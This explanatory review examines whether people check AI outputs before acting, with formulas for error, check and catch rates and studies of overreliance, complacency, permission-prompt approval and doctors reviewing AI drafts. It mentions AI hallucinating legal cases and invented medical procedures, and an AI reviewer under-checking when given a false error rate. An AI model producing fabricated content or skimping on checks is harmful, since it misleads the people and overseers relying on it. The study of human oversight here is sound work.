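# Whether people check AI outputs before acting on them

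## What counts as checking, and how it can be measured

AI systems make mistakes when they answer questions, draft documents, write software and carry out actions on a computer. Some of these mistakes are hallucinations, or made-up content, such as a court case that does not exist. The usual safeguard is a human who notices the mistake in time, and laws such as the European Union's AI Act require one for some high-risk uses. Most everyday requests have no appointed overseer, though, so only the person who made the request sees the output before it has any effect. Whether that person checks it is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on what counts as a check.

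For example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents to support a motion (asking). The chatbot returns six case names, with a citation and a paragraph on each (receiving). She may look the cases up (checking) before she puts them into a brief and files it (acting). Checking is the only step she can skip, and if she does, nothing will look different that day. Invented cases reached a New York court this way in Mata v. Avianca in 2023.

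The lawyer is the requester, the person who sends a request to an AI system and receives its output. Acting on an output means using it in a way that has consequences outside the conversation, such as filing a brief, merging code into a project, sending a message, or letting a command run. Checking, or verification, is any step that could reveal an error before the requester acts.

People understandably assume that the person who requests an output also reviews it. The requester is present when it arrives, knows what she wanted, and usually answers for the result. AI companies write this assumption into their contracts. OpenAI's terms of use require users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and its business terms make the customer "solely responsible" for that evaluation.

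A lawyer working alone with a chatbot has the opportunity to check its output, but nobody has assigned her that job, so she may not do it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that human oversight "does not arise incidentally" and that an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. They distinguish a task layer, where people do the work with the AI system, from an oversight layer, where people monitor that work. In their radiology example, the clinicians who read scans with an AI tool are in the task layer, and a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses is in the oversight layer. The lawyer has to fill both roles, and if she does not check the chatbot's output, nobody is overseeing the work.

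Knowing what she wanted helps her notice when an answer addresses a different question. It helps much less with noticing that an answer is false, since she did not already have the cases she was asking for. Liability gives her a motive to check, but the penalty comes later and only if somebody notices the error. Even people with a formal duty to approve an output can approve it without checking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) says that if human approvals in banks and similar firms are pro forma, an AI agent has more autonomy in practice than the written policy allows.

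### Grades of checking

Checks differ in the errors they can reveal, and a requester who sincerely reports having checked may mean any of the following.

| Grade | Errors it can reveal | Errors it leaves hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A glance | Wrong topic, broken format, an obvious gap | A well-formed citation to a case that does not exist |
| A full reading | Contradictions, bad reasoning, clashes with what the reader knows | A false statement that fits everything around it |
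| A test, such as running the code or redoing a sum | Failures that the test exercises | Failures that it does not exercise |
| Opening the primary source | Invented sources, misquotations, wrong figures | Relevant material that the answer left out |
| Asking a second AI | Errors that the second system recognises | Errors that both systems make or overlook |

Glancing is common among people who know roughly what they expect to see. *Grounded Copilot* (2022), an early study of programmers using GitHub's code-completion tool Copilot, found that they checked suggestions by "pattern matching", often on control structures such as loops and branches. That may be good enough when the programmer already has the code's structure in mind. But a fake legal citation has the same format as a real one, with party names, a volume, a page and a year, so pattern matching doesn't catch it.

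Reading everything helps, but people still miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies in which people inspected an AI agent's step-by-step record of its work. With the existing display, they missed small but important errors. A new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy, so confidence is a poor measure of how well people detect errors.

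Running a test checks for a defect only if the defect would change the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands in several steps to complete a programming task. The participants were confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would diagnose the particular fault.

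The lawyer's decisive step is to open the case itself in a legal database. If the case was invented, she will find within a minute that it isn't there. People who "look something up" often do something weaker. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) had 199 participants answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that gave wrong answers to half of them, while a browser extension logged the pages participants opened. Only 1% of the ordinary web pages they visited came from links the chatbot had supplied. Visiting more web pages did not predict more accurate answers. Yazan and colleagues think participants were anchored to the chatbot's answer and settled for a single page that agreed with it. The study's design probably contributed too, because the chatbot's wrong answers were the most common misleading answers in the search results, so a quick search was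 quite likely to confirm the error.

Asking a second AI is the easiest of the stronger checks, but how well it works depends heavily on which AI is used. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. He did not measure false alarms. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which used papers in astrophysics and machine learning, found an even wider spread. Three of the stronger set-ups caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest planted errors, while two open-weights reviewers built for machine-learning papers caught under 3% of all errors in their own field.

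In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who consulted more AI sources answered more accurately overall. But the association was statistically significant only for questions the first chatbot had answered correctly. When the first chatbot was wrong, and a check was needed, the estimated association was small and could easily be due to chance.

### Error rate, check rate and detection rate

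Four quantities keep these matters apart. The error rate, p, is the share of outputs that are wrong in a way that matters. The check rate, v, is the share of outputs that the requester checks. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that the requester recognises as wrong when she checks them. Multiplying the last two gives the catch rate, v × d, the share of all wrong outputs that she stops. The share of outputs that are both wrong and acted on is then

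p × (1 − v × d).

Suppose the lawyer receives 1,000 outputs over a year and 100 of them are wrong (p = 10%). She checks half (v = 50%) and recognises 60% of the errors in what she checks (d = 60%). She therefore checks 50 of the wrong outputs and recognises 30 as wrong. Her catch rate is 30 out of 100, or 30%. She acts on the other 70 wrong outputs, which are 7% of everything she received.

Under this formula, how thoroughly people check matters as much as how often they check. Someone who glances at every output and spots one error in ten has a catch rate of 10%. Someone who opens the sources for only three outputs in ten, but finds 90% of the errors in those, has a catch rate of 27%.

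Strictly, v should be the check rate for wrong outputs, which equals the overall check rate only if people check right and wrong outputs equally often. Yazan and colleagues found that the correctness of the chatbot's answer made no detectable difference to whether participants opened an outside page. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which compared ways of displaying a model's uncertainty, found that with one of the displays, participants did less outside checking of correct answers than of incorrect ones. Perhaps people check wrong answers more than right ones only when something on the screen hints at which answers may be wrong.

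*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a formula of the same form, with time in place of a yes-or-no check. If finding an existing error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), and the share of outputs with a missed error is the error rate times e^(−V/κ). With κ at five minutes, one minute of checking finds about 18% of errors and ten minutes about 86%. This formula is more realistic because it treats checking as a matter of degree. It also implies that enough time will find any error, which is true only if the person uses a method that can find it; rereading a legal brief for an hour, for example, will not reveal that a case it cites is fake.

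All of the inputs are hard to measure. Even p depends on how the output is judged. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI products that write up medical consultations, found that the share of notes with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. People who plan AI deployments sometimes assume a value for d, but it should be measured because it can greatly change how much human review is needed. *READY or Not* (2026), a method for deciding when a company's AI agent is reliable enough to deploy, treats the success of human review as a stated assumption and varies it. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases that needed human review by 23 percentage points. At the lower value, 311 of the 496 policies tested could meet their target only by sending every case to a human.

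### Why an acceptance rate is not a check rate

Software companies also have a lot of data on the acceptance rate, which is the share of AI suggestions or prompts that users approve, whether or not they check them first. Many coding agents show a permission prompt that asks the user to allow one action. Suppose that 97 of 100 such prompts are harmless and three are dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 97, and a user who clicks yes every time approves 100. A user who refuses three at random also approves 97, but these include, on average, 2.91 of the three dangerous ones. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a 97% approval rate for users of Anthropic's coding agent. Taken alone, that rate could result from excellent review or from almost none.

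The timing of acceptance is misleading as well. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, asked 21 programmers to label recordings of their own sessions with Copilot. The programmers sometimes accepted a suggestion before verifying it, because they wanted to see it with code highlighting or see where the next lines would lead. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had verified first. *It's Weird That it Knows What I Want* (2023) found that counting acceptances can both overstate and understate novices' use of suggestions. Some novices accepted code without careful review and deleted it immediately, which still counts as acceptance. Others typed out Copilot's suggestion character by character without pressing the key that accepts it, so no acceptance was counted.

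A planted-error test separates careful users from careless ones by inserting an error the researcher knows about and recording whether the person stops it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), for example, researchers put plausible misinformation into a chatbot's answers, logged what participants did, and looked for the misinformation in the work they handed in. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends a workplace version, in which reviewers receive materially wrong proposals and the system blocks the proposed action before it can do harm. A weakness of these tests is that the planted errors may not be realistic. Litvak concedes that nobody knows how his planted errors compare with the errors in real papers, and the same doubt applies to errors planted for human readers.

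A high catch rate can also mislead, because a person who rejects everything catches every error. Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong; the opposite failure, underreliance, means rejecting one that is right. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, handles the two together. It splits a person's decisions into sensitivity (d′, unrelated to the d above), the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and a criterion (c), the general readiness to say yes. If z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve,

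d′ = z(share of right outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted),

and c is minus one half of the sum of the same two terms. Suppose Ann accepts 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, while Ben accepts 60% and 10%. Ben catches 90% of errors and Ann only 60%. Yet both have a d′ of about 1.53. Ben is no better at spotting errors; he says no more often, and throws away 40% of the good outputs in the process. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies this split to people who take advice from an AI, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, conceal shifts in the criterion. A planted-error test should therefore also report how many correct outputs people refused.

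### What each kind of evidence measures

Studies of whether people check AI outputs do not all measure the same thing, even when they use the same words. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments by whether they recorded skepticism, verification or reliance. These differ because a person can doubt an answer and still use it without checking it.

Economic and psychological theories predict how often people check an output (v) from how much effort a check takes and how much they trust the system. Experiments that plant errors in answers and drafts measure the catch rate, v × d, where d is the chance that a check finds the error. If the experiments also log what people open, they can estimate v and d separately. Logs from code-completion tools give acceptance rates, which equal neither v nor d. Logs of permission prompts have the same limitation, but researchers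 can measure v × d by planting a dangerous command among the prompts.

Surveys measure v by self-report. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a chatbot tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. Browser logs provide a stricter measure by recording whether people open outside pages. Yazan and colleagues recorded no outside page for 36% to 38% of answers, depending on the question, though their extension could miss pages opened in another browser and could not show how closely anyone read. Chat logs capture only the part of v that happens inside the conversation, so they don't show when a lawyer checks an answer in a legal database.

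Court records document individual cases in which checking was skipped or missed the error, but they can't provide a rate for v × d, because nobody counts the briefs from which a lawyer removed an invented case before filing. Audits of published papers and reports come closest to measuring the whole expression, p × (1 − v × d), because they count the errors that remain after the author and any co-authors and editors have had a chance to catch them.

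## Why a person might not check: cost, trust and limited time

Skipping a check is sometimes the right decision, because checking takes time and may not be worth it if errors are rare or do little harm. But a person may also skip checks that would be worth making, because she has no time left for them or because a long run of good outputs has made her trust the AI system too much. An observer would see the same behavior in each case, but the explanations lead to different predictions about when people will check, and to different remedies.

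### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a check takes c minutes, and an error that gets through costs L minutes to put right later. The check helps only if the output is wrong (the error rate, p) and the check reveals the error (the detection rate, d). On average it therefore saves p × d × L minutes, and it is worth making when

c < p × d × L.

Suppose a check takes 5 minutes and finds 80% of errors, and a person loses 120 minutes to each error she misses. If 10% of outputs are wrong, a check saves an average of 0.10 × 0.8 × 120 = 9.6 minutes, so it is worth making. If only 2% are wrong, it saves 1.9 minutes and is not worth making. The break-even error rate is 5 / (0.8 × 120), or about 5.2%. On these numbers, a person who never checks a system with a 2% error rate is behaving sensibly, even though one in fifty of the outputs she acts on will be wrong. The threshold is much lower when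 an error does more damage. If a lawyer would lose 100 hours to an invented case, the same five-minute check is worth making at any error rate above about 0.1%.

The threshold also depends on how good the person is at checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and verify the result. The condition for verifying resembles the one above, except that finding an error saves less than the full loss, because the worker then has to redo the task and may get it wrong too. Workers who are poor at finding errors gain little from looking for them. Near the threshold, a small difference in ability can switch a worker from careful checking to none.

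To illustrate their model, Huang and colleagues fitted it to one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician read faster with the AI than alone but was right slightly less often (39.5% of cases with the AI, 44.7% alone), and the fitted detection rate was only 9.3%. At that rate, the threshold in the five-minute example would rise from 5.2% to about 45%. Huang and colleagues present the fit as a way to estimate the model's parameters, not as a test of it.

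People can also decide how long to check. Lijo calculates the best checking time for someone who takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one. In his example, a missed error wastes 600 minutes and one found in time takes 10 minutes to repair, so finding it saves 590. Another minute of checking is worthwhile until the chance that an undiscovered error remains falls to 5/590, or about 0.85%. The person should therefore spend about 12 minutes on each output if 10% are wrong, and about four minutes if 2% are wrong. In both cases, they act on errors in about 0.85% of outputs. A better AI system saves them time but doesn't reduce the errors they act on until its error rate falls below 0.85% and they stop checking altogether. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption about how quickly people find errors. Under other assumptions, the share of outputs with missed errors changes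 somewhat as the AI improves.

### When someone else bears the loss

So far the requester has borne the whole loss from her mistakes, but often most of it falls on a colleague, a client or a reader. Suppose she bears only a quarter of the 120-minute loss. At an error rate of 10%, a check now saves her 0.10 × 0.8 × 30 = 2.4 minutes on average and takes her five, so she skips it, even though it would save everyone together 9.6 minutes. A check is worth her own time only above an error rate of about 21%, so between 5.2% and 21% she will skip checks that would benefit the group, even if she knows the error rate exactly and is fully attentive.

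Lijo describes two imaginary analysts who receive the same AI draft of a financial brief. One compares it with the companies' filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst looks more productive, but somebody else will eventually have to deal with the two wrong figures.

Huang and colleagues model this gap by assuming that the institution loses more from a failure than the worker does. They show that access to AI can then make some workers less valuable to their employer, even though every worker decides rationally and knows how accurate the AI is. This can happen with workers who are poor at finding errors but delegate to the AI anyway.

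An employer might encourage checking by paying for correct results, but checking changes the result only when the AI is wrong, so the incentive weakens as the AI improves. A five-minute check that catches 80% of errors is worthwhile only if catching an error saves the requester at least 62.5 minutes when 10% of outputs are wrong, or 625 minutes when 1% are. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this, building on work by Bastani and Cachon. If pay rises linearly with accuracy, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate payment rules may slow the growth, but no rule based only on accuracy can keep the payment bounded as p approaches zero.

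Yin and colleagues' remedy is to insert wrong AI outputs into a small share of the tasks and pay a bonus for correcting them. The reward for checking then depends on how often the employer plants an error rather than on how often the AI makes one. They intend the scheme for delegated tasks in general, but their main example is data labelling, where the employer hands out the tasks and can know some of the answers in advance. The scheme would be harder to use with people who write their own prompts, because nobody else knows what they will ask.

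### When there is not enough time

A person may want to check everything and still not have the hours. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output in fields where errors are expensive, makes this point about supervisors: even motivated ones have limited capacity. If a requester has B minutes a day for checking, receives N outputs and needs t minutes for each check, her check rate v cannot exceed

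B / (N × t).

For example, a requester might have 100 minutes a day for checking, with each check again taking five minutes and finding 80% of errors. If she receives 20 outputs a day and 10% are wrong, she can check them all. On average, she catches 1.6 of the two wrong outputs and acts on the other 0.4. If she then gets a better system, with an error rate of 2%, and uses it for 200 outputs a day, she can check only 20 of them, or 10%. Four outputs a day are now wrong, and on average she catches 0.32 of them and acts on 3.68.

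This example is invented, but it shows how a person can act on about nine times as many errors after switching to a system that makes a fifth as many per output. To get back to 0.4 errors a day with the same amount of checking, she would need a system with an error rate of about 0.2%. Her risk of acting on an error has fallen slightly per output, from 2% to 1.84%, so whether she is worse off depends on what the extra 180 outputs are worth to her.

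Lack of time explains why someone skipped a check only if the check was worth making. If each error loses 120 minutes and the system is wrong 2% of the time, a five-minute check isn't worth making, even for someone with plenty of time. If each error loses 600 minutes, the same check saves 9.6 minutes on average, more than the five it takes. The requester would then want to check all 200 outputs but has time for only 20. A shortage of time should therefore make her check selectively, choosing the 20 outputs where an error is most likely or would do the most damage.

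Longer outputs also use up the time a reader has for checking. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) models a reader who checks some of the claims in a document and accepts the document if she finds no false ones. Half of the documents are sound and half contain two false claims, and the reader always recognises a false claim when she checks it. To be at least 80% sure that an accepted document is sound, she has to check 5 claims in a 10-claim document and 40 in an 80-claim document. If she checks only 5 claims in the 80-claim document, finding no false claims raises her confidence from 50% to 53%.

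*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the share of AI work people can verify tends towards zero, because companies can expand AI output by adding computing power while human oversight grows slowly if at all. This follows only if output grows faster than checks get quicker. A requester could also ask for fewer outputs, though she may not feel free to if her employer has set deadlines on the assumption that AI makes everyone faster. In an extension of their model, Huang and colleagues find that a tight time limit can lead people who would otherwise do a task by hand to delegate it unchecked, because they no longer have time for the manual work either.

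### Automation complacency

A person who works with a machine that is usually right may come to monitor it less than the effort and stakes justify. Psychologists call this automation complacency, and studied it in simulated cockpits long before AI chatbots appeared. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency occurs when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They therefore explain it mainly by where people direct their attention, and laziness may have little to do with it.

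In an early experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people monitored an automated system while doing other simulated flight tasks by hand. They missed more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it alternated between high and low. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation of learning that accounts for this effect and for the finding that occasionally returning control to the person helps. The effect fits the idea that people learn trust from a steady record, but it isn't decisive. People sensibly trying to save effort might also check less when the record is steady, because a steady record is a better guide to the next output than an erratic one.

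People can trust AI outputs more than the evidence justifies, because they often don't learn of errors in outputs they didn't check. Suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong, and a requester checks one in ten and catches 80% of the errors in those she checks. In 100 outputs, she will notice 0.8 errors on average. If she assumes that every output that caused no visible trouble was correct, she will estimate an error rate of 0.8%. That is far below the 5.2% threshold in the five-minute example, so she concludes that she can stop checking, and then she notices even fewer errors. She could avoid this mistake by counting only the 10 outputs she checked, which would give an error rate of 8%.

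*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who find out whether an AI answer is right only when they verify it, and who form too favorable an impression of the AI when they don't. When the simulated people could also see their peers using AI answers unchecked, and this made it feel normal, a measure of overreliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Making other people's checking visible reversed the effect. Biswas built the overly favorable impression into the model as an assumption, so the simulation can show what follows if people learn this way, but not that they do.

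Checking too little because of misplaced trust can lose more time than it saves. In Lijo's example, someone believes that 1% of outputs are wrong when the true figure is 10%. She checks for less than a minute instead of 12, and acts on errors in 8.5% of outputs instead of 0.85%. She appears to save about 12 minutes per task, but once the missed errors are included, she loses 33.5 minutes compared with someone who knows the true rate. If she distrusted the system by the same factor of ten, she would lose only about seven minutes.

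A person has to check many outputs before trust in an AI is justified. By Lijo's method, being 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85% requires fully auditing 352 outputs and finding no errors. For the 5.2% threshold, the number is about 57. Few people are likely to audit that many outputs before they start to skim.

### Telling economy from complacency

A fall in checking is not enough to show why people are checking less. Stein's opinion essay *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, written with the help of chatbots, describes reduced checking both as carelessness that people learn from using reliable systems and as an efficient response to the time and effort that verifying takes. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that complacency often seems the natural explanation for errors that may instead come from the way people make decisions under uncertainty. Researchers can distinguish these explanations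 by changing one condition and keeping the rest fixed.

| Change | If people economise sensibly | If people lack time | If people are complacent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors become more costly | More checking | The same amount, aimed at the costlier outputs | Little change |
| Checks become quicker | More checking | More checking | Little change |
| People learn the true error rate | No change if they already had it right | Little change | More checking if they had underestimated it |
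| A run of correct outputs, when people already know the error rate | No change | No change | Less checking |
| Other work goes away | No change | More checking | More checking |

In the last row, lack of time and complacency are hard to separate. According to Parasuraman and Manzey, complacency occurs when people have competing tasks, which is also when they run short of time.

Lijo recommends the most obvious test, which is to vary the stakes. He discusses an experiment in which management consultants who used AI on a task just beyond its abilities worked faster than a control group but were wrong more often. They may have trusted the AI too much or cared little about a low-stakes exercise, and the published data fit both explanations. Varying the stakes alone wouldn't show which is right, because someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value will also check more when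 an error does more harm, while still checking too little. A good experiment would therefore also tell some participants the true error rate.

Lijo ran part of such an experiment with an AI system, not a person, as the reviewer. When its instructions gave the true error rate, the system switched from no checking to full checking near the break-even point. When they gave a tenth of that rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. The results show that the design works, but they are not evidence about how people behave.

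Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an older experiment in which 80 students did simulated flying tasks, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong recommendation on another six. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that their gauges and other instruments were always accurate, and they could check the aid by looking at another part of the same screen. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations.

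The students with the aid relied on it heavily even though they underrated it, guessing that it was about 81% reliable when it was 94% reliable, so excessive confidence in the machine doesn't seem to explain their behavior. They may have been sensibly saving effort, since they had little to lose and responded correctly to more events overall than the other group (88.67 against 83.68 out of 100). But they did no better on the tracking task, which needed the most attention, so they don't seem to have made much use of the attention they saved.

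Another way to test the cost explanation is to make people accountable, so that they bear more of the loss from an error. If they weigh that loss against the effort of checking, they should check more. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference to their performance in a flight simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did make fewer errors, but this came from an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also already answer for their flying at work, so the experiment may have added little to what they had at stake.

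## Experiments with answers and written drafts

Skitka's students could check their computer aid by glancing at another part of the same screen. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer has to decide where else to look and then judge what she finds. In several recent experiments, researchers gave people AI text that was sometimes wrong and recorded whether they checked it and whether checking helped. Most of the text answered factual questions, but some studies with doctors used diagnostic advice or drafts of medical notes.

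### People who always check and people who never do

Yazan and colleagues, whose browser logs provide the most detailed evidence, recruited their 199 participants online and paid them £12.50 an hour plus £0.10 for each correct answer. Every question page automatically displayed the chatbot's answer, with working links to its sources. A button underneath opened a Google search for that question. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but participants shown the wrong version of the chatbot's answer read that it was Asian elephants.

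Participants opened an ordinary web page (one that was not itself AI output) for about 55% of the answers, but most people either always or never did so. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened one for all six questions, 63 for none, and 54 for some. If each person had independently had a 55% chance of opening one for each question, about six would have done so every time and about two would never have done so. Whether a wrong answer was checked therefore depended mostly on who received it.

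When asked how they decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 participants described checking under certain conditions, often when an answer sounded wrong. But in the logs, about half that number checked the web on some questions and not on others. Six questions in one sitting can't establish a lasting habit, and some people may have decided at the start how much effort to put into the survey.

Trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of who opened web pages, and people with more trust opened fewer. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so those who had checked and found errors may have reported less trust. People were also somewhat more likely to search the web when they thought a question was hard for the chatbot. Familiarity with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" didn't predict checking, but it predicted accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. Knowledge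 of chatbots may therefore raise the detection rate (d) without raising the check rate (v).

Some people may have skipped checking because the bonus was too small to justify the time, not because they were complacent. At £12.50 an hour, the £0.10 bonus equals about 29 seconds' pay. Since the chatbot was wrong half the time, even a perfect check would have earned an average of 5 pence, or about 14 seconds' pay, and few web searches are that quick. The 82 people who checked the web every time presumably did so because they wanted to be right, or because they thought the researchers expected it.

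### What the checks achieved

Yazan and colleagues found that web searches did not predict accuracy, whether they compared different people or the same person's answers to different questions. One question asked which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity, after Brazil. The study's answer was Colombia, and the chatbot wrongly answered Venezuela. A search could easily lead people back to the same mistake, because a Wikipedia page also ranked Venezuela above Colombia.

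Another question, which asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, has a debatable answer. The chatbot answered 2000, when Estonia gave internet access a legal basis. The study marked this as wrong and used 2009, when France recognised access as a basic right. Participants did worst on this question, but some of them may have found all the relevant facts and disagreed with the study about what counts as recognising a right.

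Participants who consulted other AI tools more were more accurate than other participants. But each participant was no more accurate on the questions for which they opened more AI pages than on their other questions, and the estimated effect was almost exactly zero. If a second AI had helped people catch the first one's errors, they should have been more accurate on the questions where they used it. People who consult several AI tools may just be more careful, or better at judging what they read.

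Someone who opens one AI page for every question contributes nothing to this comparison, which weakens it. Yazan and colleagues recommend other AI tools as an alternative way to verify answers, but their data only weakly support that advice.

They also tested whether a friendly manner changes what people accept, by showing half of the participants answers that began "Amazing question!" and included emojis and emotional language. The factual content was the same as in the neutral version. The warm style made no detectable difference to how often people checked, but participants agreed more often with the warm chatbot when it was wrong. The published coefficients imply that a typical participant would accept a wrong answer about a third of the time from the neutral chatbot and about half the time from the warm one.

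Yazan and colleagues stress that this effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was nearly as large (0.66, versus 0.72 for wrong ones, on the model's scale) and narrowly missed significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. Warmth did not significantly reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong, perhaps because people who rejected its answer still had to choose between the right option and two other wrong ones.

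### When an answer replaces a search

A person who accepts a wrong AI answer might have got the question wrong anyway, so an experiment needs a comparison group that works without AI. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 American crowdworkers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and paid them a flat $5 for about 20 minutes. The comparison group had 114 people. The others saw answers that were adapted from real responses by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing and presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. Four of the eight answers were wrong. All participants could use other sources.

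Some participants saw half of the answers with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The table gives the results for all four groups.

| What participants saw | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer correct | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong | Gave the AI's answer when it was right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | about 34% | about 83% |
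| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | about 67% | about 95% |
| AI answers, half with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | about 52% | about 98% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | about 60% | about 96% |

The last two columns are calculated from the two before them. Each question had two possible answers and the AI was right half the time, so the share of wrong AI answers that people adopted equals agreement minus accuracy plus 50 percentage points, and the share of right ones equals agreement plus accuracy minus 50 points. The results are approximate because Kim and colleagues report agreement and accuracy as estimates from a statistical model.

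About a third of the time, people working alone gave the same wrong answer that the AI would have given. People who saw the AI's wrong answer without a hedge gave it about two-thirds of the time, so their catch rate was about 33%. The AI's answer seems to have replaced a search that would often have found the truth. People reported searching the internet themselves for 92.9% of questions when they had no AI, but for only 19.1% when they had it. People with AI also took longer, spending 2.13 minutes on each question compared with 1.57 minutes for people without it. They were ten percentage points less accurate but about as confident in their final answers.

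People miss some mistakes that they can catch by looking at the answer alone. Shaw and Nave (2026) used an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents. Many people say 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. Checking an answer like this takes a few seconds and requires no other source.

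According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Shaw and Nave ran three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants, who could consult an AI assistant. Correct advice improved their performance, but faulty advice made them less accurate than people without AI. Consulting the assistant also made them more confident, even when it led them to wrong answers.

Shaw and Nave call this behavior cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) contrasts it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a narrow task, such as a sum, but keeps control of the larger problem. The term "cognitive surrender" describes the behavior but doesn't explain its cause. Participants who surrendered may have trusted the assistant too much or cared too little about the puzzles to spend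 even a few seconds on them.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people admit they don't know an answer less often after receiving AI advice, even when the advice is wrong and they earn money for accuracy. The experimenters chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong. They did not measure whether participants checked the advice, so participants may have looked for other sources or simply taken the AI's word.

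### Doctors and AI drafts

Doctors' expertise might help them catch more errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that compared doctors exposed to erroneous recommendations from a language model with doctors exposed to error-free ones. All the doctors had training in using AI and could choose whether to consult the model.

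The newsletter AI-Rx, apparently describing the same trial, reports that the control group scored 84.9% and the doctors exposed to errors scored 14 percentage points lower. It concludes that training doesn't protect doctors from automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice uncritically. The trial can't establish that, because every doctor in it was trained, and the drop might have been larger without training. The control group also had AI advice, so the 14-point difference doesn't show how the doctors would have done on their own.

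Radiologists reading a mammogram already have the image they need to check an AI's advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

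The fall in accuracy probably overstates the harm done by a wrong suggestion, since correct suggestions may have raised the accuracy used for comparison. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy below its level without AI.

Checking a draft is somewhat different from answering a quiz, which requires choosing an option, because an error in a draft stays there if the reader does nothing. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a test in which six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes with the help of an AI tool. An audit of 50 of the tool's drafts found one that recorded procedures nobody had performed, including applying a splint. Five of the six doctors removed the invented procedures, but the least experienced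 doctor left them in.

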